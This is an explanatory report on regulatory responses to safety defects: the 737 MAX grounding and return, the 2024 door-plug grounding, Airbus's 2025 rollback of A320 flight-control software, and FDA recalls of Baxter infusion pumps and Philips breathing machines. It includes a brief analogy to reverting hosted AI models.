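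Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, reported on a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA engineers in the Seattle office that oversees Boeing had recommended grounding the MAX during the investigation because the two accidents looked similar. Officials at headquarters and in Seattle chose to wait for more detailed data. They had some evidence suggesting that different systems had caused the crashes.

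One engineer drafted an estimate that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's guideline, but managers did not review it because detailed flight data was missing. An FAA official said the estimate suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days, NZ Herald reported.

That 25% chance over 60 days implies a risk of roughly 1.4% for the worldwide fleet during the three-day wait. US airlines had 74 of the 387 aircraft, so their share of the risk was about 0.3%, or 1 in 360. Grounding those 74 aircraft three days earlier would have affected fewer than 1,000 flights, many of which other aircraft could have flown. On this comparison, acting on the engineers' advice was the better choice, even if US crews were better prepared than average, as their unions argued. An early US grounding would also have influenced foreign regulators who were still deciding.

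Acting on similarity sometimes produces false alarms. In 1979 the FAA grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after a crash in the United States. Two earlier crashes had already damaged the aircraft's reputation. Investigators traced the new crash to a faulty maintenance procedure, and the FAA lifted the grounding after a month. Airlines had been unable to fly a whole fleet because of a fault that was not in the design, although nobody knew that when the grounding began.

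The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its usual process in 2019, and that the process was outdated. His first recommendation, listed by HSToday, was that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet. The FAA accepted it.

### Why airlines could spare the aircraft

The MAX was new in March 2019, so most airlines had only a few. *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding of the Boeing 737* (Dobush, 2019) gives the figures for US airlines, and FlightGlobal gives the shares for two airlines that depended more heavily on the MAX.

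| Airline | MAX aircraft | What they represented |
|---|---|---|
| United | 14 | 40 of 4,800 daily flights (0.8%) |
| American | 24 | 85 of 6,700 daily flights (1.3%) |
| Southwest | 34 | Under 5% of 4,000 daily flights |
| WestJet (Canada) | 13 | About 10% of the fleet |
| Norwegian | 18 | 14% of the narrowbody fleet |

For the three US airlines together, this comes to fewer than 2,300 flights a week, about 2% of their schedules. They also had a good substitute, the previous generation of 737. A bank's analysts, quoted by FlightGlobal, expected the three to have little trouble filling the gaps with 737-800s. United planned to swap aircraft or rebook passengers. Southwest let anyone booked on a cancelled MAX flight rebook for free within 14 days.

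Grounding the aircraft already in the air also went smoothly. Sixteen MAX 8s were flying into or out of Canadian airports while Garneau was deciding, 13 of them Air Canada's. The last MAX carrying passengers, a Southwest flight from Oakland, landed in Newark at about 7 p.m. on 13 March, four hours after the US order.

Air Canada, which had 24 of the aircraft, had a harder time. Within a week it had taken them out of its schedule until at least 1 July. AFP's *Canada to assess Boeing 737 MAX airworthiness without US* (2019) reports that the airline described a "domino effect" on its other flights. Norwegian, which had been flying the MAX across the Atlantic, indicated that it expected compensation from Boeing.

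If the MAX had operated a larger share of flights, grounding it would have caused disproportionately more cancellations, because airlines can cover only a limited number of lost flights. Suppose an airline can cover the loss of 5% of its flights with spare aircraft, delayed retirements and gaps in the schedule. If the MAX operates 3% of its flights, a grounding causes almost no cancellations. At 14%, the airline cancels 9% of its schedule, and at 50%, it cancels 45%.

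The risk from leaving the MAX in service grows in proportion to the number of MAX flights. The cancellations from grounding it grow faster at first, because the airline has already used up its slack. So a grounding that is easy to justify when the MAX makes up 3% of flights may be a close call at 30%, even with the same fault and evidence. Some stranded passengers would also drive, which is more dangerous than flying, adding to the harm from the substitute.

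Another year of deliveries at 52 jets a month would have added more than 600 aircraft, and Boeing planned to increase the rate to 57. Once the fleet reached the 4,800 aircraft the FAA expected, a grounding would have removed twelve times as many as in 2019, and airlines would have had no comparable reserve of idle 737-800s. Regulators would then have had much more reason to seek a lesser measure, like the conditional access in Garneau's second speech. The FAA tried such a measure in 2018, a written procedure for pilots, but it did not prevent the second crash.

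Boeing's costs were far larger than one would expect from the US airlines' first-week figures. It kept building the MAX but stopped deliveries, and by early 2020 it had about 400 undelivered aircraft. The crashes and grounding cost the company more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

### What Boeing had to show

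The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, although a short grounding had looked plausible in March 2019. Boeing had submitted a proposed change to MCAS on 21 January 2019, and the FAA intended to require the improvements by April.

Much of the extra time went on problems that nobody had been looking for in March 2019. The FAA and outside investigators identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes. Boeing changed the software to use two flight control computers at once, which meant testing a new architecture. In January 2020 the computers on a test aircraft failed to start up properly with the new software, a problem that had not appeared in simulators. In April Boeing announced two more software faults, one of which could move the stabiliser independently of MCAS.

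The grounding also exposed faults unrelated to software. Bundles of electrical wire ran too close together in about 12 places, and damage there could, in a remote case, cause the pilots to lose control of the stabiliser. Boeing asked to leave the wiring as it was, but the FAA refused. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in the fuel tanks and other interior spaces of about half of the undelivered aircraft it inspected.

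If the FAA had discovered the wiring fault while the MAX was in service, it would probably have given airlines months to fix it. Because the fleet was already grounded, the FAA could require the repair before the planes flew again. Each new discovery could therefore prolong Boeing's wait.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) and the House committee's account of the draft directive give the main conditions for return:

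- Airlines had to install the new flight control software, designed to prevent MCAS from activating wrongly. The FAA had audited its development and flown certification tests in the week of 29 June 2020.
- They had to separate the wire bundles to meet current safety rules.
- Pilots had to complete new training, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's programme. The recommended training included simulator sessions, not just the written material that Boeing had wanted.
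- FAA staff had to inspect in person every MAX built since the grounding before it could receive an airworthiness certificate.

The FAA also gathered some of the evidence on pilots that it had lacked in 2018. In December 2019 it tested the workload and responses of crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico. The FAA's new head, Stephen Dickson, took the training and flew the aircraft for two hours. This was good for public confidence, but one flight by a willing expert is poor evidence of how ordinary crews handle a surprise.

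The US order had never covered foreign airlines outside US territory, so lifting it did not allow them to resume MAX flights there. Each regulator had to lift its own ban, and several no longer wanted to rely on the FAA's judgement. Canada had accepted the FAA's original certification of the MAX, but by 19 March 2019, AFP reported, it had decided to assess the aircraft independently. It cleared the MAX in 2021.

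The regulators shared some of the work. Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in testing the training on pilots with varied experience of the MAX. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, took part in a separate review of how the FAA had certified the flight controls. But the regulators made their decisions separately, so Boeing could no longer enter every market at once by satisfying the FAA. The separate decisions also gave passengers a second check, which is more valuable when the first regulator has just approved a faulty design.

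In April 2021, after the MAX had returned to service, Boeing recommended that airlines ground some of the aircraft again because of a manufacturing fault that could affect a backup power unit (FAA, 2021).

### Certificates, and the Boeing staff who did the checking

The emergency order applied to airlines, not to Boeing. The FAA's power over Boeing came from three kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a company to build aircraft to that design, and an airworthiness certificate clears an individual aircraft to fly. Boeing needed the FAA's approval for the changed design before the fleet could return to service, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it was storing.

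Fines gave the FAA much less leverage. In December 2019 and January 2020 it proposed penalties totalling $9.3 million over weakened parts that Boeing had allegedly installed on the wings of 311 aircraft, 178 of them MAXs. That is less than 0.05% of what the crashes and grounding cost the company. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including compensation for victims' families, to settle with the Justice Department after admitting to misleading US regulators.

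A certificate gives a regulator leverage only if the regulator knows when to withhold it, and the FAA was weak at judging this. Since 1958 Congress has allowed it to delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. Under the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it can authorise a company to inspect, test and issue certificates on its behalf. In practice, employees paid by Boeing check the company's aircraft for the FAA.

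Elwell rejected the term "self-certification" because the FAA decides which matters to keep for itself and supervises the rest. He told senators that ending delegation would require 10,000 more federal employees and that European regulators delegate more than the FAA does. Some delegation is probably unavoidable, because the people who best understand a new aircraft mostly work for its manufacturer.

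The MAX case suggests that the FAA had too few people of its own to supervise the Boeing engineers acting on its behalf. In early 2021 its Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 of them, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and processes had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

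Delegation is at least easy to reverse. When the MAX was recertified, the FAA itself made the findings on the design changes instead of leaving them to Boeing's delegates, HSToday reported. It also kept the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new aircraft.

Congress made some of these changes permanent in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign FAA advisers to them. The Act also requires manufacturers to run formal safety management systems and extends whistleblower protection to their staff.

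One provision bars the FAA from delegating the certification of a safety-critical feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. Under that rule, before delegating the certification of MCAS to Boeing, FAA staff would have had to examine the mistaken assumption that pilots would recognise and stop a false activation.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the Act. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. By that December it had not formally proposed the rule on safety management systems, though Congress had told it to start work on the rule within 30 days.

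### The 2024 door plug and the limit on production

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX over Oregon. The crew made an emergency landing, and nobody was seriously injured. Within hours, the FAA grounded the 737-9s that had this type of panel.

The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, acted after a single accident, but his decision was easier than Elwell's because the missing panel left little doubt about which part had failed. The grounding covered 171 aircraft, and the remedy required no new software or pilot training. Later that month the FAA approved an inspection and maintenance procedure, and each aircraft could return to service once it had passed.

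When Whitaker allowed the grounded planes to return to service, he also penalized Boeing. The FAA would not let the company expand production of any MAX model, including those it had not grounded, though Boeing could continue to build at its existing rate.

The limit put pressure on Boeing without removing any aircraft from service. It delayed deliveries to airlines that had planned to expand, and it did not reduce the risk from aircraft already in service, which the inspections were meant to address. The limit was also relevant to a suspected cause of the faults, the push to build faster. A senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory had warned in 2018 that this push was leading tired workers to make mistakes.

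Whitaker also called for the FAA to re-examine its delegation of authority to Boeing, three years after Congress had tried to fix that delegation. He considered having an independent third party oversee the company's inspections. Over the following months, Boeing drew up a safety plan with detailed input from the FAA, which also required the company to have a safety management system.

Stricter terms for Boeing were not enough to fix the FAA's oversight of the company's factories. In October 2024 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weaknesses in this oversight still limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing, and it made 16 recommendations. The FAA was also still struggling to handle allegations that Boeing put undue pressure on staff in its manufacturing operations.

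## Airbus A320, November 2025: a fleet sent back to older software

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to remove a recent version of flight-control software from about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service, before flying them again. By the following Monday, fewer than 100 still needed work. Airlines had waited 616 days for a fix to Boeing's 737 MAX, but Airbus had one ready because the previous version of its software did not have the fault.

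### The JetBlue incident

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in a preliminary account available on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), reported that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. A message in the System Safety mailing list's *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* quotes a claim that the aircraft lost 14,500 feet in five minutes. That is an ordinary rate of descent, so it probably describes the diversion.

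On an A320, computers turn the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) help control the elevators, which raise and lower the nose. The BEA thinks the aircraft probably pitched down as control switched between the two ELACs. At first the problem seemed to be one faulty unit, and AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported on 5 November that the aircraft was already flying again with a replacement.

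Investigators had the ELACs examined in France at Thales, the manufacturer. Meanwhile, Airbus assessed the design of the whole flight control system and found a weakness in the newest ELAC software, version L104. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. It also warned airlines that day that, in the worst case, an elevator could move by itself and overstress the aircraft's structure (*Removal of ELAC B L104*, 2025).

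*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how new software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in the computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. Software cannot prevent this, but it can catch the error. The landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value so that it could repair a corrupted copy from the others. He suspects that L104 added functions without enough protection of this kind, though he says he is guessing.

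Airbus acted before L104 had been shown to be at fault. EASA called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's investigation was still open in May 2026. Airbus acted after one incident with no deaths, whereas in March 2019 the FAA still waited for better data after two MAX crashes. But Airbus had a specific technical explanation, which the regulators who grounded the MAX early did not.

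### The order and the holiday weekend

Airbus signed its alert at 5:12 p.m. in Toulouse on Friday 28 November. It told airlines to replace the software before each aircraft's next flight and warned that EASA would probably make this compulsory the same day. EASA did so without its usual consultation. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday, so the legal deadline fell almost 32 hours after the alert. After that, an affected aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could fix it.

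EASA had leverage because nobody may operate an aircraft covered by such a directive without complying with it. The FAA issued its own directive the same day and largely adopted EASA's requirements. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers needed the change. The rest could keep flying, as could unaffected aircraft elsewhere, so the regulators never grounded the whole type.

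The timing helped airlines in Europe and Asia. A320s mostly fly short and medium routes and sit on the ground overnight, and the alert arrived as many of those airlines were finishing for the day. "Our luck also held up in the timing," the head of the Saudi airline Flyadeal told Kelly, Ganapavaram and Hepher (2025), in *Global airlines race to fix jets as Airbus apologizes following A320 recall*. In the United States, the alert arrived during the day on the Friday after Thanksgiving, before the busy return journeys. American Airlines still had only four aircraft left to fix by Saturday morning.

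The table draws mainly on Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). The JetBlue figures come from Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), and the Air France figure from Aaj News' *Airbus orders emergency recall of 6,000 A320 jets*.

| Airline | Aircraft affected | Progress | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
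| IndiGo | 200 | About 75% fixed on Friday | No cancellations |
| Air India and Air India Express | Nearly 140 | About a third fixed by late Friday | Eight flights delayed at Air India Express |
| American | 209 | 4 left on Saturday morning | No further disruption expected |
| easyJet | Not given | All operational aircraft fixed by Saturday | Normal schedule planned |
| JetBlue | 150 | 13 expected to be left on Monday | About 20 flights cancelled for Monday |
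| Air France | Not given | Not given | 35 flights cancelled, 5% of a day's total |
| Jetstar | Not given | Not given | About 90 flights cancelled |
| All Nippon Airways | Not given | Not given | About 90 flights cancelled |
| Avianca | 70% of its fleet | Ten days of disruption expected | Ticket sales closed until 8 December |

The cancellations in the table come to about 235, not counting Avianca's. If each of the 6,000 aircraft normally made five flights a day, they would have made about 90,000 from Saturday to Monday, so these airlines' cancellations were about 0.3% of the total. Avianca, which had to fix most of its fleet at once, fared worst. On Monday 1 December, Airbus (2025) said fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the fix.

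### What made the rollback quick

The main reason was that airlines already had software they could trust. L103+, the version before L104, had flown on these aircraft without this fault. Airbus did not have to write, test and certify new software, work that had taken up much of the MAX's time on the ground.

The older version also had to suit the aircraft. In its alert, Airbus cleared every earlier version for this type of ELAC but told airlines to install only L103+. Going back further could have created a new danger on newer A320s, which have upturned wingtips called sharklets and computers that limit the load on the wings. Airbus had previously warned that installing ELAC software that predates sharklets on these aircraft disables the load-limiting function and exposes the wings to loads that its engineers never studied.

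The work was routine for airline engineers, who could follow a procedure already in the maintenance manual. An engineer carried a device called a data loader into the cockpit, connected it by cable and loaded the old software onto one ELAC while the other was switched off. After checking the part number, the engineer did the same for the second. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft, which at the FAA's rate of $85 an hour is $255, or about $140,000 for all the affected US aircraft, excluding parts and cancelled flights. But at least one large airline ran short of data loaders because it had never needed so many at once.

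Some older aircraft could not load the software this way, so engineers had to replace both ELACs with units that already contained L103+. Industry sources first estimated that about 1,000 or more aircraft were in this group, but lowered the estimate over the weekend. These aircraft had to wait for spare computers, which Airbus planned to lend to airlines.

Airbus lacked an up-to-date register of which aircraft ran which software. Airlines reported their changes late, industry sources told Reuters, according to the Oman Observer, and the alert did not list the affected aircraft by serial number. One Finnair flight was delayed for almost an hour while its pilots worked out which version they had. Engineers could check the version on the aircraft itself, so the delays lasted hours rather than weeks, and several airlines found that fewer of their aircraft were affected than they had feared. But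 a fault too urgent to wait for these checks would have forced airlines to ground all their A320s, including the safe ones.

### Whether the fix could have waited

Because the remedy was so easy, EASA could also have given airlines two weeks to install it during overnight stops, with hardly any cancellations. Its directive mentions a safety assessment but gives no figures. The FAA's guideline for the MAX, which allowed at most 3 expected deaths before a repair was complete, gives a rough idea of how urgent the A320 repair was.

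Suppose that L104 caused one upset like JetBlue's each year across the 6,000 aircraft, that one in ten upsets destroyed the aircraft, and that each aircraft carried 150 people. The expected toll would be 15 deaths a year, and the guideline would have allowed about ten weeks for the fix. If half the upsets destroyed the aircraft, it would have allowed about two weeks.

If airlines had fixed the fleet steadily over two weeks, the expected number of deaths in that time would have been about 0.3 on the first assumption and 1.4 on the second. By allowing this, EASA would have accepted that risk to avoid several hundred cancellations. On these numbers, the decision was closer than the smooth weekend suggests.

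The better argument for acting at once is that the risk estimate was unreliable. Airbus blamed intense solar radiation, and 2025 was a peak year in the sun's activity cycle. If a solar storm was the trigger, it could have affected many aircraft on the same day, and an average rate based on one incident would be a poor guide to the following week. Even when the expected toll is below the guideline, the FAA's method also calls for a repair as soon as is reasonably practical, which for most A320s meant overnight.

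### What the airlines gave up

Airbus had developed L104 as a safety improvement. An A320's computers normally stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. After certain failures, they switch to a more basic mode, called alternate law, in which the older software did not limit the nose angle. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that L104 added a limit to delay a stall if a pilot wrongly kept pulling back on the stick. L104 also kept other protections working after some double failures that would previously have disabled them, according to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024).

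These protections guard against loss of control in flight, which was the largest category of fatal airline accidents between 2005 and 2025, at 32%, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). But L104 was designed for a situation in which an aircraft suffers a serious system failure and the pilot then responds badly. Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accident involving its aircraft in the past ten years and about one significant upset every two years. The harm from the substitute, *s*, was therefore probably small. L104, however, had already been linked to an upset in normal cruise, with no mistake by the pilots.

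The rollback also changed what pilots could expect from the aircraft after a failure, so the flight manuals had to change too. Airbus issued a notice about this on 29 November, and in July 2026 EASA gave airlines a deadline for making the changes.

For airlines, L103+ was a nearly perfect substitute, since an A320 could fly the same routes with the same passengers on either version. An older AI model is often a much poorer substitute for a newer one, even if it is well tested and still available. A company may have given the newer model long programming jobs that the older one cannot finish, or written instructions and checks that work only with the way the newer model behaves. The developer of a hosted model knows which version it is serving and can switch everyone back without having to update 6,000 aircraft one by one, but its customers may then spend weeks repairing what they built. Anyone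 moved from Claude Fable 5 to an older model in June 2026 faced this risk. Customers can limit it by regularly running their most important tasks on the older model while the newer one is still available.

Airlines could resume flights once they had installed L103+, but L104 has not been allowed back on the affected aircraft. In February 2026 Airbus reported that 20% of the A320 fleet had the new limit on nose angle, presumably aircraft the order did not cover. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued that July, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install any later version that Airbus approves for the aircraft. Daniels assumes that Airbus will eventually restore the lost protections in a version that can withstand radiation.

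## Infusion pumps and breathing machines: recalls of devices patients depend on

Airbus could return most of its A320s to software that airlines already trusted. Makers of medical devices often have no safe earlier version to offer, and some patients would die while waiting for a replacement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sometimes leaves a recalled device in use. In 2010 it gave hospitals two years to replace a defective infusion pump, and in 2021 it advised people with recalled breathing machines to ask their doctors whether to keep using them.

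### How the FDA judges the hazard

Federal regulations (eCFR, *Title 21*) define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action against. A correction may be a repair, a new label or extra monitoring of patients, so a recalled device may stay at the bedside. The FDA uses "market withdrawal" only for minor matters, such as rotating old stock.

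*Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains that a company that starts a recall to reduce a health risk must report it to the FDA within 10 working days. The FDA then evaluates the health hazard. Under the rule reproduced in PocketLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, a committee of FDA scientists considers whether the product has already injured anyone and whether existing conditions could add to the danger. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, the committee also considers how serious the hazard is for the people exposed, how likely it is, and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be.

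The FDA uses the answers to put the recall in one of three classes. The examples and counts come from GAO.

| Recall class | Risk from using the device | Example | Recalls, fiscal years 2020 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Blood pump catheters that pierced the heart wall | 350 (9%) |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Replacement joints packed in defective bags | 3,468 (88%) |
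| III | Harm unlikely | Breathing circuits labelled with the wrong expiry date | 116 (3%) |

The FDA also sorts the devices themselves into classes but numbers them in the opposite order, so class III devices are the riskiest and Class III recalls are the least serious.

The FAA's engineers calculate expected deaths, while the FDA's committee expresses its judgement in words such as "reasonable probability". This avoids false precision but makes the result harder for an outsider to check. None of the listed questions is about what patients would lose without the device. A patient can therefore learn from a Class I recall how dangerous the device is, but not whether to stop using it.

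The classification also arrives late. In 2024 the FDA took an average of 32 business days to classify a Class I recall after the manufacturer began it, down from 45 in 2020. That November it started issuing early alerts about some potentially high-risk devices. In one case it warned the public three business days after the recall began.

### Powers the FDA rarely uses

US manufacturers and the FDA carried out 3,934 device recalls in those five fiscal years, all of them voluntary. Manufacturers found the problem themselves in 96% of cases. In another 145 cases, the manufacturer acted after the FDA pointed out a violation. The FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none.

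The FDA can order action under section 518 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The table summarises that section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Notification and other remedies*.

| Power | What the FDA must find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, 518(a) | An unreasonable risk of substantial harm, which a warning is needed to remove | Warnings to doctors, sellers and users |
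| Repair, replacement or refund, 518(b) | The same level of risk; grounds to believe that the device was badly designed or made by the standards of its time and that careless use or upkeep by others was not the cause; and that a warning would not be enough | A plan from the company, which the FDA can reject and eventually replace with its own |
| Recall, 518(e) | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | An immediate stop to distribution and use, followed by a recall |

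A mandatory recall has two stages, set out in Part 810 of the FDA's regulations. The FDA first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it. The company can have a hearing within 10 days. The FDA then either cancels the order or amends it to require a recall on a set timetable. GAO found that the FDA had used this power only four times since receiving it in 1990, most recently in 1992. The four products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

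Companies nearly always recall a device before the FDA orders them to, probably because holding out would likely lead to the same recall with more publicity and less control. Under Part 7 of the regulations, a company that recalls its own device writes the recall strategy, which covers whom it will notify and how. The FDA can recommend changes but cannot require them. If the FDA mandates the recall, it can rewrite the strategy, and the company has to report on its progress and check that customers received the message. The FDA can also issue its own public warning or ask the Justice Department to seek an injunction.

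The FDA has reason to avoid the mandatory process, which officials told GAO takes a lot of time and staff. This weakens its threat to order a recall when a company has agreed to one but resists on the details. In one case, the FDA wanted a device removed from use and the manufacturer wanted only to change the instructions. The manufacturer agreed to the removal after emails and several teleconferences. In another, the manufacturer did not want to make a press announcement that the FDA thought necessary. The FDA can publish its own warning in such cases, but some groups GAO interviewed said conflicting messages confuse people about how serious the problem is.

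The FDA also lacks the staff to oversee recalls through to the end. Officials said they often don't read manufacturers' progress reports or make inspection visits, because they prioritize Class I recalls and the early stages of recalls. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped the recall office from filling three new posts. The FDA aims to close each recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it missed that target for 74% of the recalls it had closed. A trade association told GAO that these delays can harm patients, who may choose a less helpful treatment because the better device still has an open recall.

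GAO recommended that the health department plan the FDA's recall staffing and consider asking Congress for authority over companies' strategies for voluntary recalls. The department agreed to the first and said it would consider the second.

### Where the law itself protects dependent patients

Congress placed two limits on mandatory recalls to protect people who rely on a device. Under section 518(e), the FDA cannot order a device recalled from individuals, and it cannot order one recalled from hospitals and other facilities if it determines that removing the device poses a greater health risk than leaving it in use. In both cases it must still arrange a warning for the people at risk. If warning patients directly would endanger them more than not doing so, the FDA has their doctors handle the notification.

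Under the hospital exception, the law requires the FDA to weigh the health risk of leaving a device in use against the health risk of disruption. A hospital's costs and inconvenience count only if they affect patients.

The FDA also applies this test late in the process. Once it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm, it must issue the first order, which tells facilities to stop using the device. The law makes no exception at that stage for a hospital without a substitute. The FDA could therefore tell a hospital to stop using its only ventilators days before considering whether removing them would be worse than leaving them in use.

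This legal test has had little practical effect, since the FDA has not mandated a recall in more than 30 years. The agency weighs disruption mostly in negotiations with manufacturers, where the test does not apply.

### Baxter's Colleague pumps: two years to replace 200,000

An infusion pump delivers fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate, and a fault can interrupt critical treatment. In 2010, US hospitals and other users had as many as 200,000 Colleague pumps made by Baxter. The FDA had been trying to get the pumps fixed since 1999. The pumps' faults included swelling batteries, unintended shutdowns and errors in service data, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment staff.

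The FDA seized Baxter's Colleague infusion pumps in October 2005. In June 2006 a court entered a consent decree, a court order agreed to by the company and the government, that stopped Baxter from selling the pumps in the United States and required it to correct those already in use. FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* reports seven Class I recalls of the pumps from 2005 to 2009. The agency said it had considered throughout hospitals' need for pumps, the supply of replacements and the cost of buying them.

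After repeated repairs to its Colleague pumps failed, Baxter proposed on 8 April 2010 to begin another round in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA rejected the timetable and on 30 April ordered the company to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010) quotes Baxter's chief executive, Bob Parkinson, as admitting that "the situation has languished far beyond what it should have."

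Paragraph 15 of the decree let the FDA order a recall at Baxter's expense and take "any other corrective action" to protect public health, as Shapiro (2010) explains in *It’s Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall, But The Baxter Infusion Pump*. He thinks the FDA relied on the "corrective action" phrase to demand refunds and replacements.

Without the decree, the FDA would have had to use section 518, which required it to find that the pumps were badly designed or made and offer Baxter a hearing before it could get refunds. Recalling the pumps from hospitals would have required a separate order and another hearing. Under the decree, Baxter could still propose alternatives, and the two sides spent about ten weeks settling the details, but Shapiro did not think the company was negotiating "from a position of strength". Baxter set aside $400 million to $600 million for the recall, or $2,000 to $3,000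 a pump by Shapiro's calculation.

In its final order of 13 July 2010, the FDA (2010) allowed a transition period of 24 months. It had asked hospitals of different sizes how long they needed and had considered how quickly other manufacturers could supply pumps. The order contained several measures to keep hospitals supplied while still moving them off the Colleague:

- Within two months, Baxter had to send its customers a guide that the FDA had approved. The guide listed rival pumps as well as Baxter's own, every known fault in the Colleague, and ways to reduce the risk in the meantime.
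- A hospital that wanted to keep its pumps running had four months to return a certificate of medical necessity, signed by a senior manager. It had to explain why it needed them and when it would stop using them. Growing patient numbers were not a sufficient reason.
- Baxter had to stop servicing the pumps at any facility that did not return a certificate.
- Hospitals that chose a replacement pump were told to keep the old one until they had installed the new one.
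- If Baxter missed the deadline, the FDA could claim damages under the decree, except where a hospital had already bought new pumps and needed more time to put them into service.

The refund formula also favoured hospitals. Owners received 90% of the purchase price minus depreciation over ten years, but the FDA stopped the depreciation in June 2006, the date of the decree. A hospital that had paid $5,000 in June 2005 lost 12 of 120 months' depreciation, or 10% of the price, and received $4,000. If depreciation had continued until July 2010, the refund would have been about $1,960. One of the replacement pumps Baxter could offer had a list price of $4,300, so the refund covered most of the cost of a new pump. Baxter bore the depreciation for the four years in which its repairs failed.

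The FDA wanted the Colleague pumps destroyed, but hospitals could keep using them for two years. If hospitals replaced them at a steady rate, the average pump stayed in use for another 12 months. Under Baxter's plan, with steady repairs from May 2012 to the middle of 2013, the average pump would have gone about 29 months without a fix. On these assumptions, the recall cut patients' exposure to unfixed pumps by more than half, even if Baxter's next repair had finally worked.

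An immediate ban on the Colleague pump would have reduced patients' exposure to it further but left hospitals short of pumps. Nurses can regulate a drip by hand, but the FDA considers a pump the safest method in most situations. The replacement pumps also had problems. NS Medical Devices reported that manufacturers had carried out 87 infusion pump recalls between 2005 and 2009, and that the FDA had received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events in five years, including over 500 deaths. These figures cover all brands, so they do not show how much safer patients became when a hospital replaced its Colleague pumps. In its public explanation, the FDA cited the number and severity of reports about the Colleague but gave no rate that hospitals could compare with the rates for other pumps.

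### Philips: a recall with no replacement ready

People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing during the night. A continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP) machine keeps their airway open by blowing air through a mask, and a BiPAP machine does the same with two levels of pressure. In June 2021, Philips Respironics recalled 15 million CPAP machines, BiPAP machines and ventilators worldwide. Foam that reduced the machines' noise could break down into black particles or release chemicals, which users might inhale or swallow. The possible effects ranged from headaches and irritation to cancer.

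Philips had warnings well before the recall. An investigation by ProPublica and its partners found that the company had received thousands of complaints that it did not pass on to the FDA. Philips told the agency in April 2021 that it planned to act. When the FDA inspected its factory later that year, the agency found that Philips had not adequately dealt with hundreds of thousands of complaints, according to RAPS's *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics*. The FDA had also received some complaints about contamination before the recall, but it told ProPublica that the debris could have come from outside the machines.

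Patients received conflicting advice. Philips recommended that people stop using the sleep machines but also told them to consult a doctor before changing their treatment. On 18 June, UW Health (2021), a Wisconsin hospital system, warned that stopping abruptly might be more dangerous for many patients than continuing. The FDA's advice of 30 June, quoted by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine ([AASM]), included options ranging from stopping to continuing.

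The list the AASM reproduced also included other machines, devices worn in the mouth, and surgery. The FDA gave firmer advice to people who used a ventilator at home, telling them not to stop using it before talking to a health care provider, because they might have no alternative.

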